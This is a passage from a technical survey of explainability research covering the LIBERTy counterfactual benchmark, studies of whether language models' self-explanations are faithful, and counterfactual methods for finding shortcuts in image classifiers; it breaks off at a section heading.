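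The disease dataset consists of posts to a medical forum, which the classifier labels as migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The disease is the label, and it causes seven symptoms. Changing a symptom therefore can't change the disease, and the only symptoms that affect another are light sensitivity and nasal congestion, which both affect headache.

Each dataset has 1,500 texts for the classifiers, 500 for the explanation methods, and 932 to 1,317 pairs, each made up of a test text and its counterfactual. Toker and colleagues trained three classifiers on each dataset, based on the language models DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5. They also used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o as classifiers, with instructions but no training on the task.

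LIBERTy compares eight explanation methods. To generate counterfactuals, Gemini-1.5-Pro edits the text. Its prompt specifies the change, the concepts to hold fixed, and the concepts that the change may influence.

Five methods use matching, and each averages the results of its three best matches. Approx, CEBaB's matching baseline, allows one mismatch if no exact match exists. ConVecs joins the predicted probabilities for all concepts into one vector and looks for similar vectors. The other three compare whole texts with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector. One uses a general sentence encoder, one a pre-trained DeBERTa, and one a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the label.

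LEACE removes all information about a concept that a linear classifier could find in the model's internal representation, while changing the rest as little as possible. The concept's effect is the difference between the model's output with and without that information. The researchers used LEACE only on the disease dataset, because a symptom can be absent but a gender or an age can't. They also limited it to the three trained classifiers, because it needs access to a model's internals. ConceptSHAP, the eighth method, scores a concept's importance for a whole dataset, so it appears only in the global rankings.

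### A score for order-faithfulness

LIBERTy uses the average of CEBaB's three distances as its error. It also turns the order-faithfulness criterion of Gat and colleagues into a score for single texts. For two concept changes with true effects $e_1$ and $e_2$ and estimates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(e_{1k}-e_{2k})=\operatorname{sign}(m_{1k}-m_{2k})\big],$$

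where $k$ runs over the $K$ labels. The benchmark averages this over texts and pairs of changes.

Suppose a better education changes a classifier's probabilities for "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended" by (−0.5, +0.2, +0.3), and volunteering changes them by (−0.1, +0.1, 0). The difference between the two effects is (−0.4, +0.1, +0.3). An explanation estimates (−0.2, +0.15, +0.05) for education and (−0.1, 0, +0.1) for volunteering, a difference of (−0.1, +0.15, −0.05). The signs agree for the first two labels but not for "recommended", so the score is 0.67. Multiplying both estimates by ten would leave the score unchanged but make the error much larger.

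Random guessing would score about 0.5 if no two effects were equal. A method that estimates the same effect for both changes gets no credit unless the true effects are also equal.

### Matching beat generation

The table averages the results over five classifiers and three datasets, except for LEACE.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
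| Matching, ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, pre-trained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generation with Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease dataset, three classifiers) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Generation put the effects in the right order no more often than guessing would. LEACE's scores look worse still, but it was tested on only part of the benchmark. On the dataset and classifiers used to test LEACE, generation scored close to it, with an error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47. Matching with the fine-tuned encoder had an error of 0.29 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79 on the same dataset and classifiers.

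Generation's order-faithfulness varied widely around its average. It was 0.71 for DeBERTa-v3 on the nurse interviews but 0.10 for Llama-3.1 on the disease posts. Random errors would not produce a score as low as 0.10, so either many of the estimates were exactly equal or they were consistently in the wrong direction. Leaving out this result would raise generation's average only to 0.52.

### Which concepts matter most overall

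To rank concepts globally, LIBERTy averages the effects of each concept change over the dataset, adds up their absolute values across the labels, and averages over a concept's possible changes. It then calculates the share of concept pairs that a method orders correctly.

Matching with the fine-tuned encoder got 85% of the pairs right, ConVecs 82%, Approx 77%, the sentence encoder 73% and the pre-trained encoder 69%. LEACE got 62% on the disease dataset, generation 61% and ConceptSHAP 41%. Generation did better here than on single texts, as one would expect if some of its errors cancel out. On the nurse interviews it got 77%, a higher score than two of the matching methods.

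Gat and colleagues had proved that approximate counterfactuals rank average effects correctly if their errors average to zero. Judging by the 61%, Gemini's edits don't seem to meet this condition, but each ranking uses only a few hundred original texts, so some of the mistakes must be due to chance.

Toker and colleagues also list the three most important concepts for one classifier per dataset and conclude that every method misses at least one. For Qwen-2.5 on the nurse interviews, the true top three were gender, department and age. The fine-tuned encoder listed seniority instead of department, and generation listed race instead. For GPT-4o on CVs, the top three were work experience, education and race, and both methods missed race. On the disease posts, however, the fine-tuned encoder found all three for DeBERTa-v3 (light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness), but in the wrong order.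 Generation, LEACE and ConceptSHAP missed at least one top concept in every case listed for them.

### Why the result on CEBaB reversed

On CEBaB, generation had an error of about 0.3, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to CEBaB's use of human edits, which means a language model scores well by editing as a person would. On LIBERTy, it scores well by making edits that agree with the benchmark's rules, which it has never seen. For example, when the applicant becomes a man, nothing in the original statement would lead Gemini to add a bachelor's degree.

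However, missing knock-on changes can't be the main cause. Generation had its highest error, 0.67, on the disease posts, where most changes have no knock-on effects and a small edit should be correct. Approx and ConVecs had lower errors than generation, even though they also ignore knock-on changes. They look for texts in which every other concept has kept its value, such as the same education when gender changes.

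The prompt made little difference either. The researchers tried four prompts for the three trained classifiers on CVs. They report that the one used in the main experiment performed best, but their results show an error of 0.57 for it and 0.54 for another, called "Fix All". Despite its name, that prompt lists all the concepts and lets Gemini adjust those that depend on the changed one. Matching with the fine-tuned encoder had an error of 0.28 on the same tests, so switching to "Fix All" would have closed little of the gap.

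Matching may also benefit from a common author. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts available for matching, whereas Gemini made the edits. If the two models describe a mild headache differently, a classifier may react to the wording. But all five matching methods have this advantage, and not all of them had low errors. Outside the disease dataset, the error was 0.50 for the sentence encoder, 0.51 for the pre-trained encoder and 0.49 for generation. The two encoders did put effects in the right order more often than generation (0.63 for both, against 0.55), so a common author may help with ordering. Having GPT-4o make the edits would test this directly.

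The fine-tuned encoder may also resemble some of the classifiers it has to explain. Both it and one of the classifiers are DeBERTa models trained to predict the label, so they probably treat the same texts as similar. The table shows errors averaged over the three datasets.

| Classifier | Generation | Best other matching method | Matching, fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
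| T5 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The fine-tuned encoder's lead over the other matching methods is largest for DeBERTa-v3 and almost disappears for Llama-3.1. Resemblance therefore probably explains much of the encoder's excellent result for DeBERTa-v3. It probably doesn't explain the reversal, because without DeBERTa-v3 the encoder's average error would be 0.39, still well below generation's 0.56.

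For the two classifiers not trained on the task, the reversal depends heavily on the disease posts. On the other two datasets, the average error for these classifiers was 0.48 with generation, 0.44 with the fine-tuned encoder and 0.51 with ConVecs. For GPT-4o on CVs, generation had a lower error than the fine-tuned encoder (0.43 against 0.50), but its order-faithfulness was also slightly lower (0.60 against 0.65).

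The three methods that clearly led overall all used encoders trained on the dataset's own texts, either to predict the label or to recognise the concepts, while Gemini had no such training. This fits a broader version of the researchers' explanation, in which generation fails because the language model lacks information about how these texts express a concept as well as about the causal rules. The difference in training can't be the whole explanation, because CEBaB's matching baseline also used trained concept predictors and did worse than ChatGPT.

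The fine-tuned encoder is also not a safe choice for other data. Toker and colleagues describe their ranking of the matching methods as similar to the ranking on CEBaB, but on CEBaB an encoder trained on the star ratings had an error of 0.66, the same as random matching.

### What the counterfactuals show about the classifiers

The reference counterfactuals also show how strongly each classifier reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the label probabilities, which gives a sensitivity between 0 and 2. For the nurses and the CVs, they also use the equations to calculate the effect on the correct label.

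| Classifier | Nurses: race | Nurses: gender | Nurses: age | CVs: race | CVs: gender | CVs: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Effect on the correct label | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

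Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o were less sensitive than the trained classifiers to most demographic changes. The researchers suspect that developers reduced this sensitivity after the models' initial training. GPT-4o's result on the CVs supports this explanation, because its sensitivity to gender was only 0.21 even though the prompt told it to use both professional and demographic information.

But the trained classifiers had learned from data in which demographics influence the label, and the other two hadn't, so a difference would be likely even without any such effort. On the nurse interviews, Llama-3.1's sensitivity was low for all seven concepts (0.21 to 0.23), including non-demographic ones such as department and seniority, so it may just be the model's reaction to any rewritten interview. GPT-4o was more sensitive to an applicant's race and age than to certificates (0.23) or volunteering (0.25).

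The clearest exception is GPT-4o's sensitivity to a nurse's race, which was higher than any other classifier's and higher than the effect of race on the correct label. Some or all of this sensitivity may come from department, because changing the race in LIBERTy often changes the department too, and GPT-4o is most sensitive to department (1.20). Averaged over all pairs of values, a change of race shifts the department equation by 0.67 points and a change of gender shifts it by 0.5, while age has no influence on department. GPT-4o's sensitivities to race (0.72), gender (0.59) and age (0.30) follow the same order. Separating the direct influence of race from its influence through department would require counterfactuals that change race but hold department fixed.

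Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen-2.5 learned the causal structure best. On the nurse texts, its sensitivities to the seven concepts were the closest to the concepts' true effects on the correct label, with an average gap of 0.10. On the CVs, DeBERTa-v3 was closer than Qwen-2.5, with an average gap of 0.18 against 0.22, even though its sensitivity to work experience was 0.29, far below the true effect of 0.87.

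### Causal graphs from the disease posts

In June 2026, a team that included two of LIBERTy's four authors used the disease posts for a different kind of explanation, a graph of how a language model gets from a text to a diagnosis (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*). The model first diagnoses the posts and proposes concepts that distinguish its diagnoses. It then edits each post repeatedly, strengthening or weakening the link between one concept and one diagnosis. The procedure rejects an edit that misses its target or changes more than one or two other concepts. Finally, an algorithm infers from all the texts which concepts influence each other and the diagnosis.

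For Gemini-2-Flash, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B, the concepts matched the symptoms in LIBERTy's equations, a check that would be impossible with ordinary forum posts. The links between the concepts differed from model to model. The equations can't be used to tell which links are right, because the graphs describe the models' reasoning and not how the texts were generated. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues instead tested how well they could predict a model's diagnosis from the concepts that point directly to it in the graph. These concepts gave an accuracy of 63 to 67%, compared with an average of 56 to 61% for other sets of concepts. The method relies on edits by a language model, an approach that did badly on these same posts in LIBERTy. Its filter may miss some bad edits, since the model that writes them also judges which concepts have changed.

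## Language models that explain their own classifications

On CEBaB and LIBERTy, a language model edited texts to explain a different model. A language model that classifies texts can also explain its own answers when a user asks it to. This takes one more prompt and no access to the model's weights. But the explanation may be convincing and still have little to do with how the model classified the text.

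In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested three styles of self-explanation. For a counterfactual, the model edits the text so that it would give the opposite answer. For an attribution, it lists the words needed to determine the answer. For a redaction, it returns the text with those words blanked out.

### The self-consistency check on one film review

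To check an explanation, the user first asks the model to classify a text, for example a film review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown. The user then asks for an explanation, which yields an altered text. For an attribution, a program produces this text by blanking out the listed words. A fresh session of the same model classifies the altered text with the original prompt, because in the same session the model might repeat the label the user had just requested. A counterfactual passes if the new answer is the opposite label, and an attribution or redaction passes if the model can no longer classify the text.

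In one example, the reviewer of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly calls it awful and the worst in a long time. The reviewer also complains that it seems to be set in America and that Ned has an Irish accent. The version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters classified the review as negative and gave these explanations:

| Style | What the model changed or listed | New answer | Result |
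|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Rewrote the review, which now calls the film a must-see | Positive | Pass |
| Attribution | Listed "awful" and "worst" | Negative | Fail |
| Redaction | Blanked out Ned's surname, "America" and "Irish" | Negative | Fail |

The prompt had asked for as few edits as possible, but the review grew from 50 words to 89 and kept almost none of its original phrasing. The model passed by correctly predicting its answer to this one new text. Because the rewrite removes both insults and also plays down the complaints about the setting and accent, the pass doesn't show why the model called the original negative. Even a short edit can fail to show this. Adding "Only joking, I loved it" would probably flip the label without changing anything that had made the review negative.

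The failures are also hard to interpret. "Awful" and "worst" may well have been the most important words, but the remaining complaints were enough for a negative answer. The redaction is much worse because it leaves both insults in, yet it gets the same result. The model also chose entirely different words for the two prompts, although both asked for essentially the same ones.

A model can also pass without any special self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues point out that it will pass if it imitates people well enough both when it classifies and when it edits. A useful control would be to have a different model write the edits. If those edits flipped the label just as often, passing would be no evidence of self-knowledge. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) cites a related objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that many faithfulness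 tests only measure whether a model's outputs agree with each other.

### Early comparisons

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's own attributions with LIME and with occlusion, which removes one word at a time and records the change in output. ChatGPT labelled 100 sentences from film reviews, giving its confidence in each label and an importance score for every word. When it gave the label first, its attributions and LIME's both reached 0.27 on the deletion test, compared with 0.20 for occlusion. On the retention test, where lower is better, ChatGPT scored 0.22, LIME 0.20 and occlusion 0.23.

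No method performed best on every measure, although the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. The tests may not have been sensitive enough to distinguish them, since ChatGPT's stated confidence often stayed the same when one word was removed. Self-explanation took far fewer queries and much less time than LIME, which needed an average of 183 queries and about 20 minutes per sentence.

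Madsen and colleagues used labels alone instead of confidence scores. They tested five models on four tasks and found that the best kind of explanation depended on the model and the task. On film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, attributions for Mistral 7B and redactions for Falcon 40B. The large Llama 2 model gave reliable counterfactuals only on film reviews. Its attributions were reliable only on simple questions about where people are and on judging whether one passage implies another. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

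The test excludes every text that the model had misclassified. Otherwise, a model that had called a positive review negative could pass by returning the review unchanged and then classifying it correctly. Excluding these texts makes the test cleaner, but it leaves out explanations of the model's mistakes.

### Counterfactuals on six datasets

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They picked a target answer at random, asked the model for a text that would produce it, and measured validity in a fresh session and with the earlier conversation visible. The table shows medians over the seven models, with the range in brackets. The last column gives the range of edit distances for valid counterfactuals, as a percentage of the longer text's length.

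| Task | Validity, fresh session | Validity, conversation visible | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 94% (42–99) | 86% (32–100) | 42–80% |
| Decisions about a person, such as a loan | 84% (33–90) | 67% (9–90) | 14–61% |
| Financial tweets | 82% (65–88) | 94% (35–100) | 34–57% |
| Relation between two sentences | 72% (23–91) | 86% (29–98) | 29–45% |
| Income above $50,000, from census data | 53% (0–100) | 99% (0–100) | 5–69% |
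| School mathematics | 4% (0–13) | 54% (17–86) | 5–79% |

The mathematics task is much harder because only one answer counts as a success. In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total. Llama 3.1 correctly answered 16. When the researchers asked it to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26 in a fresh session. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked.

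Median validity on the same mathematics problems rose from 4% to 54% when the model could see the conversation. The conversation included the requested answer, so many of the extra successes probably come from the model repeating it. Checking self-explanations in the same session would therefore make them look far better than they are.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks the model to identify the parts of the text behind its answer and then change only those. This had no consistent effect on validity or on the size of the edits. The largest reported gain in validity, from 0% to 74% for the larger Mistral model on mathematics, looks like an error in the table. With the conversation visible, the same model's validity fell from 86% to 1%, and no other model shows a similar pattern on this task, so the two columns may have been swapped.

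The researchers write that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often. But with the ordinary prompt, the larger model of the same family had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons, and the smaller one did in five.

### Large edits that work and small edits that fail

Edit distance measures how much a model changed an input, but doesn't show whether a smaller change would have flipped the classification. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) solved this by using tables small enough to contain every possible input. Their house-price data combine 20 floor areas with one to five bedrooms, one to four bathrooms and one to four floors, which makes 1,600 houses. They asked each model whether each house would cost more than $1.5 million. This gave them the model's whole decision boundary, so they could look up the nearest house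 with the opposite answer.

They measured distance as the average change across the $p$ features, each divided by its range:

$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}.$$

The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original minus the distance of the nearest valid one. Suppose a house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the nearest house that the model prices above $1.5 million differs only in having 4,000 square feet. That house is 0.03 away. The largest house in the data is also valid, but it is 0.64 away, so its excess distance is about 0.62. A house with 3,500 square feet would be a smaller change, but it isn't valid because the model doesn't price it above $1.5 million.

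Each model received two prompts. One asked only for a house that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such change and explained the distance formula. In the table of house-price results, an exact match means the model found a nearest valid counterfactual.

| Model | Validity, any edit | Excess distance, any edit | Validity, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit | Exact match, smallest edit |
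|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.32 | 15% | 0.01 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 0.35 | 13% | 0.01 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 | 11% |
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 | 24% |

When the models were not asked for small edits, they usually went far past the decision boundary. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. This counterfactual is valid but uninformative, because the same house would be valid for almost any cheap house. When the models were asked for the smallest change, most of their edits were too small to change the classification. The pattern was the same for income and heart disease, although 67% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's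 small edits on income were valid.

The low excess distances in the second condition overstate how well the models did, because the average leaves out invalid counterfactuals. A program that always added 500 square feet, the smallest change possible in these data, would have an excess distance of zero whenever it succeeded, even though it used no information about the model. The rate of exact matches is a better measure because it counts failures too. Over all models and datasets, it rose from 2.9% with the first prompt to 14.9% with the second, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

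A simple search through the model's own answers would always find a valid counterfactual with the smallest possible edit, so the task does not force a trade-off between validity and small edits. Mayne and colleagues therefore looked for what the models lacked. When they reworded Llama's income question in 50 ways, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time, so an unstable decision boundary was not the main problem. The reasoning models picked the closest of four houses in 98 to 100% of trials, so arithmetic was not the main problem for them either.

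However, 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning traces contained no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. The model often wrote as if it were explaining some other classifier. Instructing it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show whether the strongest current models have the same weakness.

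### Model size and edits to text

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten 2024 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models classified film reviews and judged whether one text implies another. People had marked the words that support each correct label, so the researchers could also calculate the share of a model's edits that fell on those words. This share measures plausibility as the term is used for attributions, meaning agreement with human reasons. The table shows some of the results with the basic prompt.

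| Model | Reviews: validity | Reviews: text changed | Reviews: edits on marked words | Implication: validity | Implication: text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 50% | 33% | 22% | 26% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 30% | 36% | 65% | 24% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 12% | 44% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 39% | 29% | 53% | 24% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 27% | 33% | 80% | 21% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 22% | 54% | 94% | 23% |

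Larger models were much better at flipping their own labels. Averaged over the tasks, model families and prompts, validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also placed more of their edits on words that people had marked, but these percentages should be compared with the score from editing words at random, which would equal the share of the text that was marked.

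On reviews, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed far less text than the smallest one and succeeded far more often, so validity and small edits don't always conflict. A likely reason is that a model can reverse a review's sentiment using common knowledge of language, for example by replacing "dull" with "engaging", but can't use common knowledge to find the floor area at which a particular model's price estimate passes $1.5 million. If so, success on reviews is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than success on house prices would be. The two studies also measure the size of edits differently. Kalyvas and colleagues include failed counterfactuals in their averages, so an unchanged copy of the text would get the best possible score for closeness.

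They also tried prompting the model to name the decisive words and then change only those. This prompt gave the smallest edits in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the largest share of edits on marked words, also in 15. They conclude that it makes explanations look better but less faithful, meaning less often valid. Their figures don't support this as a general rule. Validity was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 combinations and lower in nine, and it averaged 63% instead of 62%. It fell on both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models, so the conflict that Mayne and colleagues found may apply to those.

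An explanation can be valid even when the original answer is wrong. In one example, the model answers that "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. It then changes "animal" to "cat", and its answer becomes "no". The edit is valid, and it is useful because it suggests that the model treats a text as implying a statement when the two are only compatible.

### Whether the three styles are equally hard

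A counterfactual can introduce new evidence for the opposite label, while an attribution or redaction can only remove evidence. Madsen and colleagues also set no limit on how much a model could redact, so a model could pass by redacting everything, although they didn't observe this. Their pass rates therefore can't show that one style of explanation is more faithful than another.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, limited every explanation to one word, which the model had to list, redact or edit. An explanation passed if the label changed. The researchers built one-word explanations to train two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2. They measured each word's influence by occlusion, which means blanking out the word and measuring how much the probability of the model's original label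 falls. Suppose the model calls "I hate waking up early" negative with a probability of 0.95, and blanking out "hate" lowers this to 0.40. The influence of "hate" is then 0.55. If no other word has more influence, the attribution is "hate", the redaction blanks it out, and the counterfactual replaces it with a word the model suggests for the opposite label, such as "love".

The table shows the share of explanations that passed for tweets with two possible labels, positive and negative.

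| Style and model | Before training | After training | Constructed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 7B | 12% | 30% | 34% |
| Redaction, 7B | 10% | 27% | 34% |
| Counterfactual, 7B | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| Attribution, 13B | 14% | 26% | 30% |
| Redaction, 13B | 11% | 20% | 30% |
| Counterfactual, 13B | 30% | 60% | 44% |

The constructed examples give a rough upper limit for attributions and redactions. With two labels, blanking out a word changes the answer only if the original label's probability falls below one half. Each example uses the word that lowers this probability the most, so if blanking out any single word changes the answer, blanking out this one does. Only about 30% of tweets had such a word for the 13B model. Its 26% after training is therefore close to the best possible result and doesn't mean that three quarters of its attributions were wrong. Counterfactuals have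 no such limit because the model can choose both the word to replace and the new word. On these, the 13B model did better than its training examples. The styles are therefore not equally likely to change the answer, even though each edits only one word.

### What training changes

Training on explanations raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 cases across both models, three tasks and three explanation styles. The exceptions were the 7B model's attributions for news topics and the 13B model's redactions and counterfactuals for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on correct labels instead of explanations usually had little effect or lowered the pass rate.

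The gains also carried over between styles, and a model trained only to list influential words often became better at redacting or replacing them. This makes sense because the researchers built all three kinds of training example from the same influential word. The gains carried over less well to new tasks. Attribution training on tweets raised the 13B model's pass rate by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics, while the other two styles didn't help reliably. When the models could use any number of words, only attributions improved consistently at each length.

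Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy after training, but attribution training lowered the 13B model's accuracy from 82% to 60% on news topics and from 81% to 65% on sentence pairs. A less reliable classifier may change its answer after almost any edit, which would raise the pass rate even if the explanations were no better. Accuracy on tweets rose from 71% to 79%, so this is less likely to explain the gains there. Comparing each explanation with a random word, before and after training, would separate this effect from any improvement in the explanations.

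Cheah and colleagues chose the edits themselves, which makes their test harder for a model to pass by making large edits. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question, recorded whether the model's answer changed, and checked whether its explanation mentioned the insertion. One question was why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The explanation should mention the word "secretly" if adding it changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", but not if the answer stays the same.

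In two models with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between how much an insertion influenced the model's answer and whether its explanation mentioned the insertion was initially close to zero. Reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between the two raised the correlation to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a task the models hadn't trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning taught models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, but their explanations still didn't mention it. Training on inserted random words carried over only weakly to inserted user opinions, and only for Llama.

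Self-explanations may be useful even when they are imperfect. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that they helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to changed questions, though the benefit depended on the kind of change.

Agreement between an explanation and a model's behaviour can also improve because the behaviour changes. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained each to match the other. When they trained only the explanations, a separate model's accuracy at predicting refusals from the stated rules rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behaviour to follow the rules, the failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%. The second result is good for safety, but a user who wants to know why the original model made a decision would get an explanation that fits the retrained model instead.

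## Finding shortcuts in image classifiers

Researchers also use explanations to repair models. They find a shortcut that an image classifier relies on, retrain the classifier, and check whether it makes fewer mistakes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five correction methods, three of which use explanations.

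### What a saliency map shows and what a counterfactual adds

One of their classifiers separates smiling from unsmiling faces. Every photograph has a watermark in the lower right corner. In 98% of the training images, the watermark is opaque if the face is smiling and faint if it isn't. On test images without this link, the classifier was right only 51% of the time.

To find the image regions behind the classifier's predictions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output back through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, a neuron with a share of 6 and two inputs that contribute 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The resulting maps highlighted the watermark and, for some smiling faces, gave the mouth little relevance.

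Saliency maps don't show which property of a highlighted region matters. In a counterfactual for an unsmiling face, the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became more opaque, which identifies opacity as the property. This advantage of counterfactuals matters more when a shortcut has no specific location, such as a colour cast over a whole tissue sample. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) add in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* that saliency maps of bird photographs often look alike for right and wrong predictions.

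A saliency map also can't highlight something absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned from sheep pictures with a red square in one corner, and then mistook many sheep without the square for cows. A saliency map of a misclassified sheep can't reveal the square, but a counterfactual generator that can draw the square could add it.

Maps are also less useful to someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted signals. Attributions, concept methods and rankings of training examples were ineffective when the user didn't know the signal, especially when it was a blurred background. Attributions also raised false alarms about models that didn't use the signal. *Explainer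 Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some explanations. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) detected shortcuts present in only a few images by summarising maps over meaningful image regions.

### How a diffusion-based generator edits an image

Delzer and Bender generated their counterfactuals with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. SCE uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into clean ones. It repeats the step

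$$z\leftarrow z-\gamma\,\nabla\big(\hat f\circ d\circ\cdots\circ d\big)(z+\varepsilon),$$

where $z$ is the current image, $\varepsilon$ is added noise, each $d$ is a denoising step and $\gamma$ sets the step size. Passing the gradient back through the denoising steps suppresses changes that would make the image unlike the training data.

SCE trains a smoothed copy of the classifier, $\hat f$, to imitate the original. Following the copy's gradient helps the search avoid small irregularities that could produce an adversarial example. The search stops only when the original classifier's output changes. After every step, SCE restores the original pixels in parts of the image to confine the edit to a few regions. To produce a second counterfactual, it blocks the changes it made in the first. For a classifier of blond hair, one counterfactual changed the hair colour and another changed features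 associated with gender.

The same paper proposes several measures of quality. The flip rate is the same as validity. The carry-over rate is the share of successful edits that also change the label from a second copy of the classifier, trained from a different random start. Sparsity compares the largest change in a human-readable property with the average change in the others. If a smile changes by 0.8 and the other properties by 0.1 on average, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 0.875. Diversity is one minus the cosine similarity of two edits. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that disappear after retraining with the counterfactuals. The table shows results for a smile classifier that relied on a watermark.

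| Generator | Flip rate | Carry-over rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34% | 56% | 2% | 38% |
| DiME | 89% | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| FastDiME | 58% | 15% | 0% | 8% |
| SCE | 94% | 100% | 31% | 70% |

All four generators use diffusion models, so realism alone doesn't explain SCE's lead. But the carry-over rate favours SCE, because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and is scored with another.

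### Five datasets with known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender used five datasets, each with a proper feature and a shortcut:

| Dataset | Task and proper feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Facial expression | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital |
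| Follicles | Cell layers around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

In the Follicles data, the link between size and growth stage occurs naturally. The other datasets each have two versions of 1,000 images. In the first version, exceptions, such as unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark, make up 2% of each class. In the second, only one class has rare exceptions, and the other is evenly split on the shortcut feature.

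Each rare group has only eight training images and two validation images, so a classifier can memorise the training images and still fail on new ones. Delzer and Bender therefore report the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, and the accuracy for the worst group.

### Five ways to correct the classifier

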